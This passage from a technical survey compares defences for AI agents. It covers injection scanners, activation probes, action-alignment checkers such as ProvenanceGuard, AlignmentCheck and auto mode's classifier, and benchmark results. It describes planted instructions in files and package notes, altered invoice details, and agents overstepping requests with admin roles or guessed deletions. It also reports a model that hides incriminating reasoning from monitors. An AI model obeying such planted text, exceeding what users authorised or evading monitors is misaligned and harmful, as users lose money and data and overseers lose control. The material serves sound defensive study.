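where $R_b$ is the word's rank in the harmless collection and $R_m$ its rank among the attacks. Rank 1 is the most frequent word, so a large positive difference marks a word that is typical of attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one of these trigger words, a third with two and a third with three. The researchers checked every sentence by hand. Since all of them are harmless, every flag is a false positive.

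| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks missed on other test sets | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 2.9% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI's classifier, version 2 | 43.4% | 51.4% | 16 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety model | 0.3% | 71.7% | 787 ms |
| GPT-4o, asked to identify injections | 13.3% | 20.9% | 7,907 ms |
| InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own classifier | 12.7% | 22.6% | 15 ms |

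The first Prompt Guard missed few attacks, but it flagged all but three of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of those sentences, but it missed most of the attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the score is useful only alongside a detection rate.

Other developers could copy a remedy that Li and Liu used in training InjecGuard. After an initial round of training, they gave the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts around the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and detection of attacks improved slightly. In an earlier step, they had added examples of attacks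 in e-mails, tables and other formats, which led the classifier to catch more attacks but also to flag more harmless sentences.

Later studies have used NotInject as a source of difficult harmless examples. Akinrele and Gowda mixed its sentences with 339 attacks and tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit that uses the same ProtectAI classifier. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the harmless sentences, LLM Guard caught only 0.3% of the attacks. It was among the best scanners they compared on a more conventional benchmark, so a good score there doesn't show that a scanner can tell attacks from harmless text that sounds suspicious.

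Their experiment also counts against simple keyword rules. A basic model that used only word frequencies caught 54% of the attacks at the 5% setting. When they added flags for typical attack phrases, its detection rate dropped to 5%, because the flags also fired on NotInject's harmless sentences. The basic model may have done well partly because the attacks all came from one dataset and had regularities in their wording, but those regularities would have helped the version with flags too.

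*Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) reports NotInject results for several general safety models. Granite was the worst affected, with a false-positive rate that rose from 1.8% for sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% for those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%. These rates are much better than the early results for dedicated injection detectors, but, as with Llama Guard 3, a low false-positive rate does not show that a model can detect injections.

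NotInject tests suspicious vocabulary, but a working agent must also read genuine instructions that it should follow, such as a supplier's request to file an invoice under March. A later benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from outside sources and found that defences that looked effective on fixed tests often blocked these instructions. This kind of false positive is more serious for a mail assistant because better handling of the word "ignore" would not correct it.

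### Using a language model as the scanner

A full language model costs more to run than a small classifier, but it can consider meaning and follow a written definition of what to look for. The developer must also stop the untrusted text from taking over the scanner itself. GitHub's Canary therefore gives its scanning models no tools and accepts only two answers from them, "harmful" or "harmless". Three models examine each input separately, and the program blocks the input if no two agree or if their output is malformed.

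A written policy defines harm for the task at hand. GitHub Next gives the example of a software update containing a note that tells automated reviewers to call the package safe, and a script that runs during installation. The note is the harm under the prompt-injection policy because it tries to control the reviewer's conclusion. Alarming subject matter alone is not enough for a flag under that policy. If the developer switches to the malicious-package policy, which doesn't require rebuilding the scanner, the script matters instead.

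In a June 2026 test on 590 inputs, half of them harmful, the best combination of three cheaper models missed four harmful inputs and flagged no harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8, a more expensive model, missed three on its own and also flagged no harmless ones. The three-model combination averaged about 53,000 tokens per input, partly because all three models had to read everything, and that much usage would be hard to justify for every email.

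The results look far better than those of the small classifiers, but the test was easier in one respect. Only 190 of the inputs were tests for prompt injection, and GitHub made the harmless half of these by removing the attacks from real attack conversations, not by selecting inputs for suspicious wording as Li and Liu did for NotInject. With zero false positives among 295 harmless inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. A scanner that has only the text also still cannot determine whether a change of bank account is genuine.

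### Testing what the text makes a model do

A detector can test whether untrusted text changes a model's behaviour, rather than whether it contains an instruction. DataSentinel instructs a separate language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted text. If the key is missing from the reply, DataSentinel flags the text because something in it has displaced the task.

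For this to work, the test model has to be easier to divert than the agent it protects. DataSentinel therefore trains it to omit the key when a text contains an injection and to repeat it when the text is clean. This training alternates with a search for injections that the model still fails to detect, so Akinrele and Gowda describe DataSentinel as a game between defender and attacker. How much the training helps against a real adaptive attack has to be tested experimentally.

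The hidden-key test takes one model call per text and needs neither the user's request nor access to the agent's internals. It can miss malicious text that contains no instruction. If an invoice lists a false bank account number, for example, the test model would still repeat the key, and the harm would occur only when the agent later paid the invoice. The test could also wrongly flag a legitimate instruction if the test model followed it instead of repeating the key.

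MELON tests the agent itself after the agent has read the text and proposed a tool call. It reruns the agent with the same tool results but replaces the user's request with an unrelated, neutral task, then compares the tool calls from the two runs. If the mail assistant tries to forward the mailbox in both runs, the user's request cannot be the reason, so something in the mail probably caused the call. If the assistant saves an invoice only in the original run, the user's request is the likely cause.

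This comparison needs no list of suspicious phrases, and it can avoid flagging a planted instruction that has no effect on the agent. However, it requires roughly twice as many model calls, and it can raise a false alarm when the user has told the assistant to do what a supplier asks, because the second run may also follow the supplier's instructions. It would probably miss the changed account number, because without the request to pay the invoice, nothing in the second run prompts a payment and there is no matching call to find.

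### Reading the model's internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and they can change before its output does. TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early detector built on this idea. It records the activations once after the model reads the user's request and again after the model reads the outside text, then takes the difference:

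$$\Delta = h(p, d) - h(p)$$

Here $p$ is the request, $d$ is the outside text and $h$ is the vector of activations at the last token. A probe, a small classifier trained on such vectors, uses $\Delta$ to estimate whether the text has introduced a new task. Since the request is part of both measurements, $\Delta$ mostly reflects what the text added.

A probe adds little computation because the agent's model has to process the text anyway. The main drawback is that it needs access to the model's activations. A company that runs its own open-weight model can read them, but a customer who rents a model through an online interface usually cannot. A developer also has to train a new probe for each model.

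Later methods measure other internal signals, and they may not all detect the same thing. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, a study from the company Operant AI, Gupta and Tembey (October 2026) compared five of these methods on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls, all in the same format, with the user's task and the outside text in separately labelled fields.

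The researchers then divided the attacks by outcome, counting an attack as successful only if the model's response materially did what the attacker wanted. If the model quoted the planted instruction, warned about it or refused it, the attack had failed. Another language model judged each response twice, and doubtful cases went through a further review. On Qwen, 800 attacks succeeded and 1,200 failed, and on Gemma, 569 succeeded and 1,431 failed. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, so these proportions do not estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

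They report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. The table gives one value for successful attacks and one for failed attacks, each measured against the same harmless controls.

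| Method | What it measures | Qwen: successful / failed | Gemma: successful / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | How far attention moves from the user's task to the outside text | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that a tool result contained an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | How much the outside text resembles a system instruction inside the model | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
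| J-lens | Attack-related concepts in the model's activations | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| PIShield | Differences between clean and injected prompts | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |

On both models, Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and Role Confusion separated successful attacks from harmless text better than they separated failed attacks. J-lens and PIShield separated the failed attacks better, and on Gemma, J-lens was close to chance on the successful ones.

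Attention Tracker has the simplest mechanism. Attention is the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one, and it runs through many parallel components called heads. The detector first uses a small set of normal and attack examples to find heads that shift towards an injected instruction. For each of these heads, it computes at the last token of the prompt

$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(\text{trusted})}{A(\text{trusted}) + A(\text{untrusted})}$$

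where $A$ is the total attention to that part of the prompt. The attack score is 1 minus the average focus. A model has to draw on the planted text to obey it, which may explain why the score was highest for successful attacks.

### An injection that is present and one that the model obeys

The opposite pattern in PIShield and J-lens may arise because an obvious injection is easier both to recognise and to refuse. Gupta and Tembey propose that these two methods measure whether the model recognises an attack, while the other three are closer to measuring whether the text influences the response. The exposure probe does not fit this proposal neatly. Its developers trained it to detect injections whether or not the model obeyed them, yet it did better on successful attacks, so the training labels alone cannot explain the split.

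Differences in length, wording or source between successful and failed attacks might also contribute. A longer passage could draw more attention whether or not the model obeys it. The study covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format, and the researchers adapted several methods to fit that format. The exposure probe, for instance, was trained on full agent runs but scored single prompts here. The evidence for a difference between the two groups of methods is stronger than the evidence for any ranking within them.

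BASIS, a separate detector whose results Gupta and Tembey summarise, provides better evidence for the distinction. Its probe for the presence of an injection separated attacks from clean text with an AUROC of 1.000 across six models. But the same score predicted which attacks the model would obey with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a probe trained directly on obedience averaged 0.953. This comparison included only attacks, so the presence of an injection could not explain the result.

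A single overall score can hide the difference. On Qwen, where 40% of the attacks succeeded, Attention Tracker's overall AUROC was

$$0.4 \times 0.949 + 0.6 \times 0.691 \approx 0.794$$

J-lens had a slightly higher overall score, 0.811, although it was far worse on the successful attacks. The order would have reversed if the test set had contained a larger share of successful attacks. A ranking of detectors by overall score therefore depends partly on the mix of attacks chosen for the benchmark.

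The right measure depends on the decision it supports. Before the agent reads a supplier's mail, the program should detect any planted instruction, even one that would fail, because the attack may succeed on a later attempt. Once the agent has read the mail and is about to act, evidence that the text is influencing its response is a better reason to stop the agent than the presence of an instruction. Four of the five methods can produce a score before the response begins. J-lens, as the study used it, also used the first 20 tokens of the response, so it cannot stop the model from starting to respond.

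### What to do with flagged text

LlamaFirewall, Meta's framework around Prompt Guard 2, drops a flagged page from the agent's context. This keeps the injected instruction away from the agent, but a false positive removes information the user may need. Anyone who could add a suspicious phrase to a document could prevent the agent from reading it. Canary blocks flagged input before the main agent receives it, and the developer can quarantine the input or send it to a person. This approach suits a queue of software packages better than a live conversation.

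Auto mode's input probe runs on Anthropic's servers and scans file contents, web pages, shell output and responses from external tools before they enter the conversation. When it flags something, it only adds a warning, so the agent still receives text that was flagged by mistake. Anthropic has published error rates for its action classifier but not for this probe, so it is unclear how often the probe flags harmless text or misses an injection.

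A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. The exposure probe's developers examined 634 steps in which Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had encountered an injection and the probe had detected it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. A current Claude model may respond much better to an explicit warning, but this result is a reason not to rely on the warning alone.

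The action classifier that backs up the warning also has a gap, because it receives no tool results. If the user asks the mail assistant to pay an invoice whose account number someone has altered, the probe may find no instruction to flag, and the classifier cannot check where the number came from.

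## Comparing a proposed action with the user's request

An action check can stop a harmful call even when the input scan missed the planted instruction behind it. But its developer has to define what it means for a call to fit a request and decide how much of the agent's conversation the checker may read. Meta and Anthropic made opposite choices about whether the checker should read the agent's reasoning.

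### The action-alignment function

The idealised judge $H_a$ that Siu and colleagues use to define indirect injection also serves as a formal definition of an action check. This action-alignment function takes the proposed action $a_t$, the trajectory so far $Tr_{t-1}$ and the objective $o_0 = H_p(p)$, which another function, $H_p$, extracts from the user's prompt:

$$H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) \in \{0, 1\}$$

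A result of 1 means the action serves the objective. The trajectory matters because the same call can be right at one step and wrong at another. For example, if the user wants the mail assistant to save each invoice and then archive the message, archiving is wrong until the attachment is in the folder.

A separate function tests the trajectory as a whole:

$$H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0) \in \{0, 1\}$$

$H_{Tr}$ returns 1 if the actions and results so far are consistent with pursuing the objective. It would return 0 for a cooking assistant that had begun to browse flight prices. The two tests can give different results. Siu and colleagues imagine the same assistant turning on the device's microphone to record the conversation in the room when the user has only asked for recipe suggestions. The session is still about recipes, so $H_{Tr}$ is 1, but the request does not authorise recording, so $H_a$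 is 0. Harm can also build up from several actions that each pass $H_a$, which is a problem for session monitors.

The two functions also differ in timing. $H_{Tr}$ covers the trajectory only up to step $t-1$, so it leaves out the action under review, which $H_a$ tests while the program can still refuse it. If the mail assistant's first step outside its task is a payment, $H_{Tr}$ can return 0 only after the payment has gone through.

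To decide whether an action serves the user's request, $H_a$ has to test whether the request authorises the action, not just whether the action would help. A recording might well reveal which ingredients the household likes, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge, and the user's medical records might reveal an allergy. Both actions could lead to better recipes, but $H_a$ is supposed to return 0 for both. A checker that tested only for usefulness would also let an agent search the user's files for a spare password, because the password would help it finish the job.

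Real checkers approximate $H_a$, usually by using a language model as a judge. Siu and colleagues caution that such judges may be inconsistent and that an attacker may be able to mislead them, but they find some support for comparing behaviour with the task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a filter that restricts an agent's tools according to its task cut the attack success rate by 88%, whereas marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's prompt cut it by at most 28%.

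### Three ways a call can fail to fit

The simplest judge receives the user's request and a proposed tool call and decides whether they match, with little guidance on how to decide. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) replaces this unguided decision with a search for evidence. It uses provenance analysis, an established method in database research for tracing where a result came from. Each part of a tool call must have a source in the user's request, the tool's documentation or the results of earlier calls.

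One classification divides misaligned tool calls into three kinds. In the first, the agent picks the wrong tool, such as one that sends money to Daniel when the user asked to request $30 from him. In the second, the tool is right but a parameter has no basis, such as an amount of $300 when the user wrote $30. In the third, the request is vague and the agent picks one reading without justification. For example, a user says to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it, although the user might have wanted to decline it or just hear about it. The classification leaves out attackers and hidden motives, so in every case the agent has misunderstood or guessed.

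Each kind corresponds to a condition that an aligned call must meet. Let $t$ be the tool, $q$ the user's request and $s$ a subtask, meaning a piece of work small enough for one call. The choice of tool is justified if

$$\exists d, s:\ \text{SpecifiedBy}(t,d) \wedge \text{ContributeTo}(s,q) \wedge \text{RelevantTo}(d,s)$$

A tool passes if some documentation $d$ describes it and the documented tool is relevant to some subtask that would advance the request. A money-transfer tool fails in the Daniel example because transferring money to him does not advance a request to collect money from him.

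For the parameters, let $a$ be the set of parameters and their values, and let $E(q,h)$ be the facts available in the request and in the history $h$ of earlier calls. Then

$$\forall (p,v) \in a\ \ \exists e \in E(q,h):\ \text{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e)$$

Every parameter value in a tool call must follow from some piece of evidence, and the completed call must be a suitable way to do the subtask. The value need not appear word for word in the evidence. For example, a payment of $1,700 follows from two months' rent owed at $850 a month. The body of an email is exempt from the evidence requirement because the agent is supposed to compose it.

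The interpretation is justified only if no other call would also meet these conditions for the same subtask. Taken literally, this rule is very strict. If a request to file an invoice permits either a folder for the month or one for the supplier, the agent would have to stop and ask which to use. In practice, how often it stops depends on which alternatives the judging model treats as meaningfully different.

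### ProvenanceGuard and its results

ProvenanceGuard, the implementation by She and colleagues, applies the conditions in three stages and blocks the call at the first failure. It first lets through tools that their developers have labelled as only reading information. For any other tool, it takes the subtask from the agent's own plan and has a language model judge whether the tool is relevant to that subtask.

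In the next stage, a model identifies which parameters ought to have a source, looks for evidence for each one and checks that the completed call would carry out the subtask. The last stage tests whether the request is vague. The model receives the context without the proposed call and judges whether that context would justify more than one action. She and colleagues hide the call because a model that saw it might rationalise the agent's choice or look for objections to it.

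This method was compared with two simpler ones. A direct prompt defined the three kinds of misalignment and asked the judge for a verdict. A provenance prompt added the tests described above but still asked for everything in one answer. Eleven language models were each used as the judge, with five runs on each recorded agent trace.

The traces came from two benchmarks. The researchers took tasks that lacked necessary information from Agent-SafetyBench, had GPT-5 attempt them and labelled the results by hand, which gave 148 misaligned traces and 34 aligned ones. WorkBench supplied 62 traces with a wrong action and 326 successful ones, judged against the benchmark's own record of correct actions.

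| Average over 11 judging models | Direct prompt | Provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned traces interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful traces interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

On Agent-SafetyBench, most of the improvement came from telling the judge what evidence to look for, and the rest came from splitting the work into stages. The stages mattered more for unnecessary interruptions on WorkBench, where the judge interrupted successful work even more often with the provenance prompt alone than with the direct prompt.

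Some individual results differ from the averages. With GPT-5 as the judge, the direct prompt missed only 2.3% of the misaligned WorkBench traces, compared with 7.4% for ProvenanceGuard. But the direct prompt asks a loose question, and it caught more misaligned traces by objecting more often overall. It also interrupted 45.2% of the successful traces, compared with 13.2% for ProvenanceGuard.

The false-positive rate is the least certain result. She and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in interruptions of the 34 aligned traces, but caution that the sample may be too small to reveal one. The measured rate of 14.5% is about five traces. Since the traces averaged only about two steps, a mail assistant that works for forty steps could face many more interruptions per task.

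ProvenanceGuard made 3.6 model calls per case on average. Across the four commercial models with measured costs, it cost about 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct prompt. A case took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on a single graphics card.

The method can miss attacks because it counts the results of earlier tool calls as evidence. If someone has altered the account number on an invoice, the altered number has a source, so it passes the parameter test. This follows from the decision to study honest mistakes. To use the method against prompt injection, a developer would also need to specify which sources may supply which parameters. For example, a supplier's invoice could supply the amount due, but the account number would have to match one the user had already saved.

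### What the checker may read

More context helps a checker understand an action, but the extra text may come from an attacker or contain the agent's own excuses. Published checkers differ accordingly:

| Checker | Earlier tool calls | Agent's reasoning | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | Yes | Only the planned subtask | Yes |
| AlignmentCheck | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auto mode's classifier | Yes | No | No |

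All three also receive the user's request.

AlignmentCheck is the experimental action check in Meta's LlamaFirewall. After each agent action, a language model receives the user's goal, a shortened record of the agent's reasoning and calls, and the latest action with the reasoning behind it. Chennabasappa and colleagues include the reasoning because agents often state why they are acting, for example that they are transferring money because a website told them to. They exclude tool results because an instruction planted there could mislead the checker as well as the agent.

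The AlignmentCheck prompt tells the model to flag an action only if it is clearly unrelated to the user's objective, and to let it pass in cases of doubt. For example, reading a user's private notes during a request for renewable-energy news counts as misaligned. An action related to the objective passes even if it does not directly serve it. This rule is suited to detecting attacks that replace the user's task with a completely different one. It would probably be too lenient to catch the mail assistant's drift from filing invoices to paying them, because the two tasks are related.

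Meta tested AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios with simulated smartphone applications, and half of the scenarios contained attacks. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it caught more than 83% of the attacks and flagged 2.5% of the harmless scenarios. On recorded AgentDojo runs, it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, more than the input scanner Prompt Guard 2 did. The share of completed tasks fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, so AlignmentCheck stopped nearly one in ten of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Using both detectors lowered the attack success rate to 1.75% and task completion to 42.7%. The smallest Llama models were poor judges because they stopped too much legitimate work.

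An agent's reasoning can mislead a checker. In one case from Meta's benchmark, a user had asked an agent to fill a shopping cart, but text planted in a search result made it look as if the user had changed their mind. The agent wrote that the user had changed the request and began to look up saved apartments. AlignmentCheck flagged the action because it compared it with the original request, but a checker that trusted the agent's account would have concluded that the user had allowed it. Withholding tool results from the checker does not keep an attacker's influence out of its input, because the agent can repeat the planted claim as its own reasoning. To reduce this risk, Chennabasappa and colleagues suggest scanning the checker's input with Prompt Guard.

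OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a guardrail that checks tool calls and, separately, their results. Before a call runs, a language model compares it with the user's goal, so a request for the weather in Tokyo would not justify a bank transfer. After the call, the guardrail checks the returned data and would flag a weather report that came with the user's bank balance. Each check produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail flags the call or data if the score reaches the developer's threshold, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. Like AlignmentCheck, it does not flag related actions that help with the goal.

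In a test on 1,000 synthetic records of agent conversations, half of them misaligned, the default judge (GPT-4.1 mini) caught 98.6% of the misaligned cases with a false-positive rate of 1% and a median time of about 1.5 seconds. The example OpenAI gives from the test is an agent that looks up bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. A checker could catch such obvious mismatches and still miss an unauthorised action that resembles the requested one.

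The smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none of the misaligned cases at a 1% false-positive rate, but it caught 80% at a rate of about 1.5%. It probably gave many items the same top score, including a few harmless ones, so no threshold could separate them. Developers should therefore check the scores a judge produces before relying on fine adjustments to the threshold.

### Why auto mode withholds reasoning and results

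When auto mode's written rules leave an action to the classifier, the program first removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of its own calls and all tool results from the transcript, leaving only the user's messages and the executable part of each call. Anthropic worries that an agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved an action, or that the agent surely owned the file it was about to delete, and that the classifier might accept the argument.

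Withholding tool results is also the classifier's main protection against prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's stored passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the action doesn't match the request, because the user did not ask to send passwords anywhere.

The evidence for this design is the test mentioned earlier, in which adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that without them the classifier performs better because it has less text to process and is less exposed to the agent's way of presenting its actions. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for the drop and reports the two additions together, so the cause could be the agent's messages, the tool results or the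 length of the transcript.

This finding is compatible with Meta's results because the two companies tested different failures. An agent that has obeyed a planted instruction may attribute its action to a website, which helps the checker. An overeager agent writes a justification that sounds reasonable. Seeing the agent's reasoning may therefore help a checker catch the kind of attack Meta tested, but make it harder to catch the kind of overreach Anthropic tested.

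Because the classifier does not see tool results, it cannot trace where a value came from. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent searches the cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier receives the job's identifier but cannot determine whether the agent found it in a search result or invented it. In either case, it should block the deletion, since the user never named that job, which might belong to a colleague. ProvenanceGuard could trace the identifier to the search, but it would still need to treat a similar name as weak evidence of ownership.

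After outside testers found attacks that the classifier missed, Anthropic gave it information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public or private. The command alone may not show whether code is going to a private team repository, which can be routine, or to a public one, which can be a leak. The classifier also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

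The surrounding program can look up a few specific facts and give them to the checker along with the call, without passing on a whole document or the agent's argument. For the mail assistant, it could report whether an account number matches the supplier's saved details and whether the user has opened a message. An action check could then catch the altered invoice and the archiving of unread mail, neither of which it could judge from the call alone.

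### When the plan and the action disagree

An agent's plan can conflict with the user's request, with the agent's action, or with both. If the plan is to request $30 from Daniel but the call sends him $30, comparing the plan with the call reveals the mistake. But that comparison misses the mistake when the plan itself is wrong, as with the forwarded mailbox.

ProvenanceGuard is partly vulnerable to the forwarding case. Its formal condition requires the subtask to advance the user's request, but the implementation takes the subtask from the agent's plan and checks only whether the tool suits that subtask. The ProvenanceGuard paper acknowledges that if the plan has already departed from the request, it can justify a wrong call. The paper considers having the guardrail make its own plan, but this would take longer and could introduce new errors.

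Their experiment also provides little evidence about agents whose plans and actions differ. Neither benchmark recorded the agents' plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed each one from input that included the call the plan was supposed to justify. A plan inferred from a call will usually fit that call, whereas a real agent might write a plan and then do something else.

An agent can choose the right tool and still propose an action that doesn't match the user's request. In an incident inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the call because the role granted far more access than the user had requested. A plan that mentioned only "setting up billing access" would have been consistent with either a read-only or an administrative role, so the comparison had to include the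 details of the call.

Anthropic treats action checks and monitors that read the agent's reasoning as complementary. An action check can catch a call that breaks a rule even when the model hides its aim, and a reasoning monitor may detect the aim behind calls that look harmless. But reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning and could evade monitors that read it.

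If an agent admits in its reasoning that an action departs from the user's request, the developer has good reason to stop it, but the absence of such an admission is weak evidence that the action is safe. The developer can therefore run the reasoning monitor separately from the action check and use the monitor's findings only as grounds for blocking. The agent's explanation then cannot lead the action check to approve the action.

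### Auto mode's two stages

Auto mode's classifier follows a fixed set of instructions, to which users can add their trusted systems, block rules and exceptions. It first compares the action with the block rules, then looks for an exception, and finally checks what the user authorised. The default list has more than twenty block rules, which cover irreversible loss and leaks, weakened security, code or destinations that the user has no basis to trust, and changes that skip review or affect other people.

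The classifier must judge an action by its effect, not by the text of the command. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the contents of the script count as part of the action. If the agent chains several commands, the classifier judges them as one. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as an instruction to make changes. This is nearly the opposite of AlignmentCheck's rule that doubtful actions pass.

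In the first stage, the model outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it outputs no, the action runs. If it outputs yes, the second stage gives the same model the same input, except that the final instruction is now to reason carefully before deciding. Because almost all of the input is unchanged, the program can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

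Anthropic published results in March 2026 for the first stage alone and for the full process:

| | Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The program blocks an action only if both stages say to block it. The second stage can release an action but cannot catch one that the first stage missed, so adding it can only lower the false-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate. What matters is how selectively it releases actions. Of roughly 850 false alarms from the first stage, it released about 810, or 95%. Of the 982 synthetic thefts that the first stage had caught, it released about 39, or 4%. For the overeager actions, the share of correct catches that it released was

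$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.17}{1 - 0.066} \approx 0.11$$

Careful reasoning removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also let through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the quick filter had caught. The thefts were easier to detect, although many used disguised commands. Sending secrets to an outside address seldom fits any coding request, whereas an overeager action usually extends something the user did ask for.

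The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. The 10,000 real calls came from Anthropic employees, whose projects and infrastructure may differ from those of other users.

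The same figures can justify different choices for different users. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but accepts that it may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful review of critical infrastructure.

### Mistaking a related remark for consent

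In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as deleting something or overwriting a project's shared history, but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as standing permission.

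The mail assistant could fail in the same way. If its user says that an invoice is overdue, a classifier might recognise a payment as risky but treat the remark as permission. The user has shown concern about the invoice but has not specified who should pay it, when, or from which account. A good check has to find consent to the particular action and to the scale of its effects.

Anthropic tried to correct the error by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users do not normally list every operation that a task requires, so a classifier that required an exact description of each one would block work that the user obviously wanted. Anthropic had the same problem when it tried a version that received no user messages.

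An experiment that varies only the permission and keeps the action the same can isolate this problem. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of fifty such scenarios. Each describes one operation, including details such as its exact amount or recipient, in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For instance, a refund might be valid while a manager's delegation is active and invalid after the manager withdraws it. A checker that always blocks or always allows refunds gets half the cases wrong.

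The researchers tested eight checkers on 160 of these cases, half permitted and half forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model for applying written policies, were right on all 160. Three others each allowed between six and seventeen forbidden operations and refused between eight and fifteen permitted ones. Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. It classifies harmful content, and a refund is not harmful content, so it is unlikely to block one.

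The perfect scores suggest that a language model can apply permissions reliably when they are written as explicit grants, limits and withdrawals. They are weaker evidence that it can interpret the casual remarks that misled Anthropic's classifier. On a larger set of 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two access-control systems, even the best checkers made mistakes. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%, but it let a user view a folder because he owned one document inside it. As in auto mode's consent errors, the model treated a real permission as covering more than it did. Safeguard instead refused 174 of 767 permitted requests, in one case because it missed access that a person had gained indirectly through another role.

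Adding a second checker does not necessarily help. Requiring every checker to approve an action reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each request, this removed the only wrong approval but refused another 171 permitted requests. Letting any checker approve an action has the opposite effect. Auto mode works this way, since either of its two stages can allow an action.

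A checker can also appear strict because it often fails to give a usable answer. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out the relevant policy, its findings and its evidence in a structured format, and in repeated runs it failed to give a usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The program ran an operation only after a usable approval, so each failure looked like a refusal. In one run, none of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but unusable answers had stopped 58 of them and real denials only 22. Just ten of the 80 permitted operations ran. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, still no forbidden operations ran, and the number of permitted ones that did rose to 71.

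For the most harmful actions, the safest remedy is to block the action without asking the classifier to judge whether the user consented. Anthropic now applies a hard deny to sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A developer could treat payments by the mail assistant the same way. For less serious actions, the program can ask the user a question that names the action and its extent, such as whether to delete twelve listed branches from the shared server. A yes covers those twelve branches, so neither the agent nor the classifier has to infer permission from a remark about tidying up.

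## Detecting drift over a long session

When the mail assistant gradually moves from filing invoices to paying them, an action check that compares each call only with the most recent steps may miss the change. A session monitor keeps a running record, so it can measure how far the work has moved since the start.

Some violations arise only from a combination of steps. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that must keep its advisers' information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer may contain information related to the deal. Both agents have acted within their permissions, and only a monitor that follows both can detect the breach.

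### What to compare the session with

A monitor can compare the current step with the user's original request, an approved plan or the agent's usual behaviour, and each comparison leads to different errors.

| Reference | What it can catch | What it misses | What it flags wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | Small extensions that add up | A violation that the request itself leads to | Work on a revised request; subtasks that look unrelated to it |
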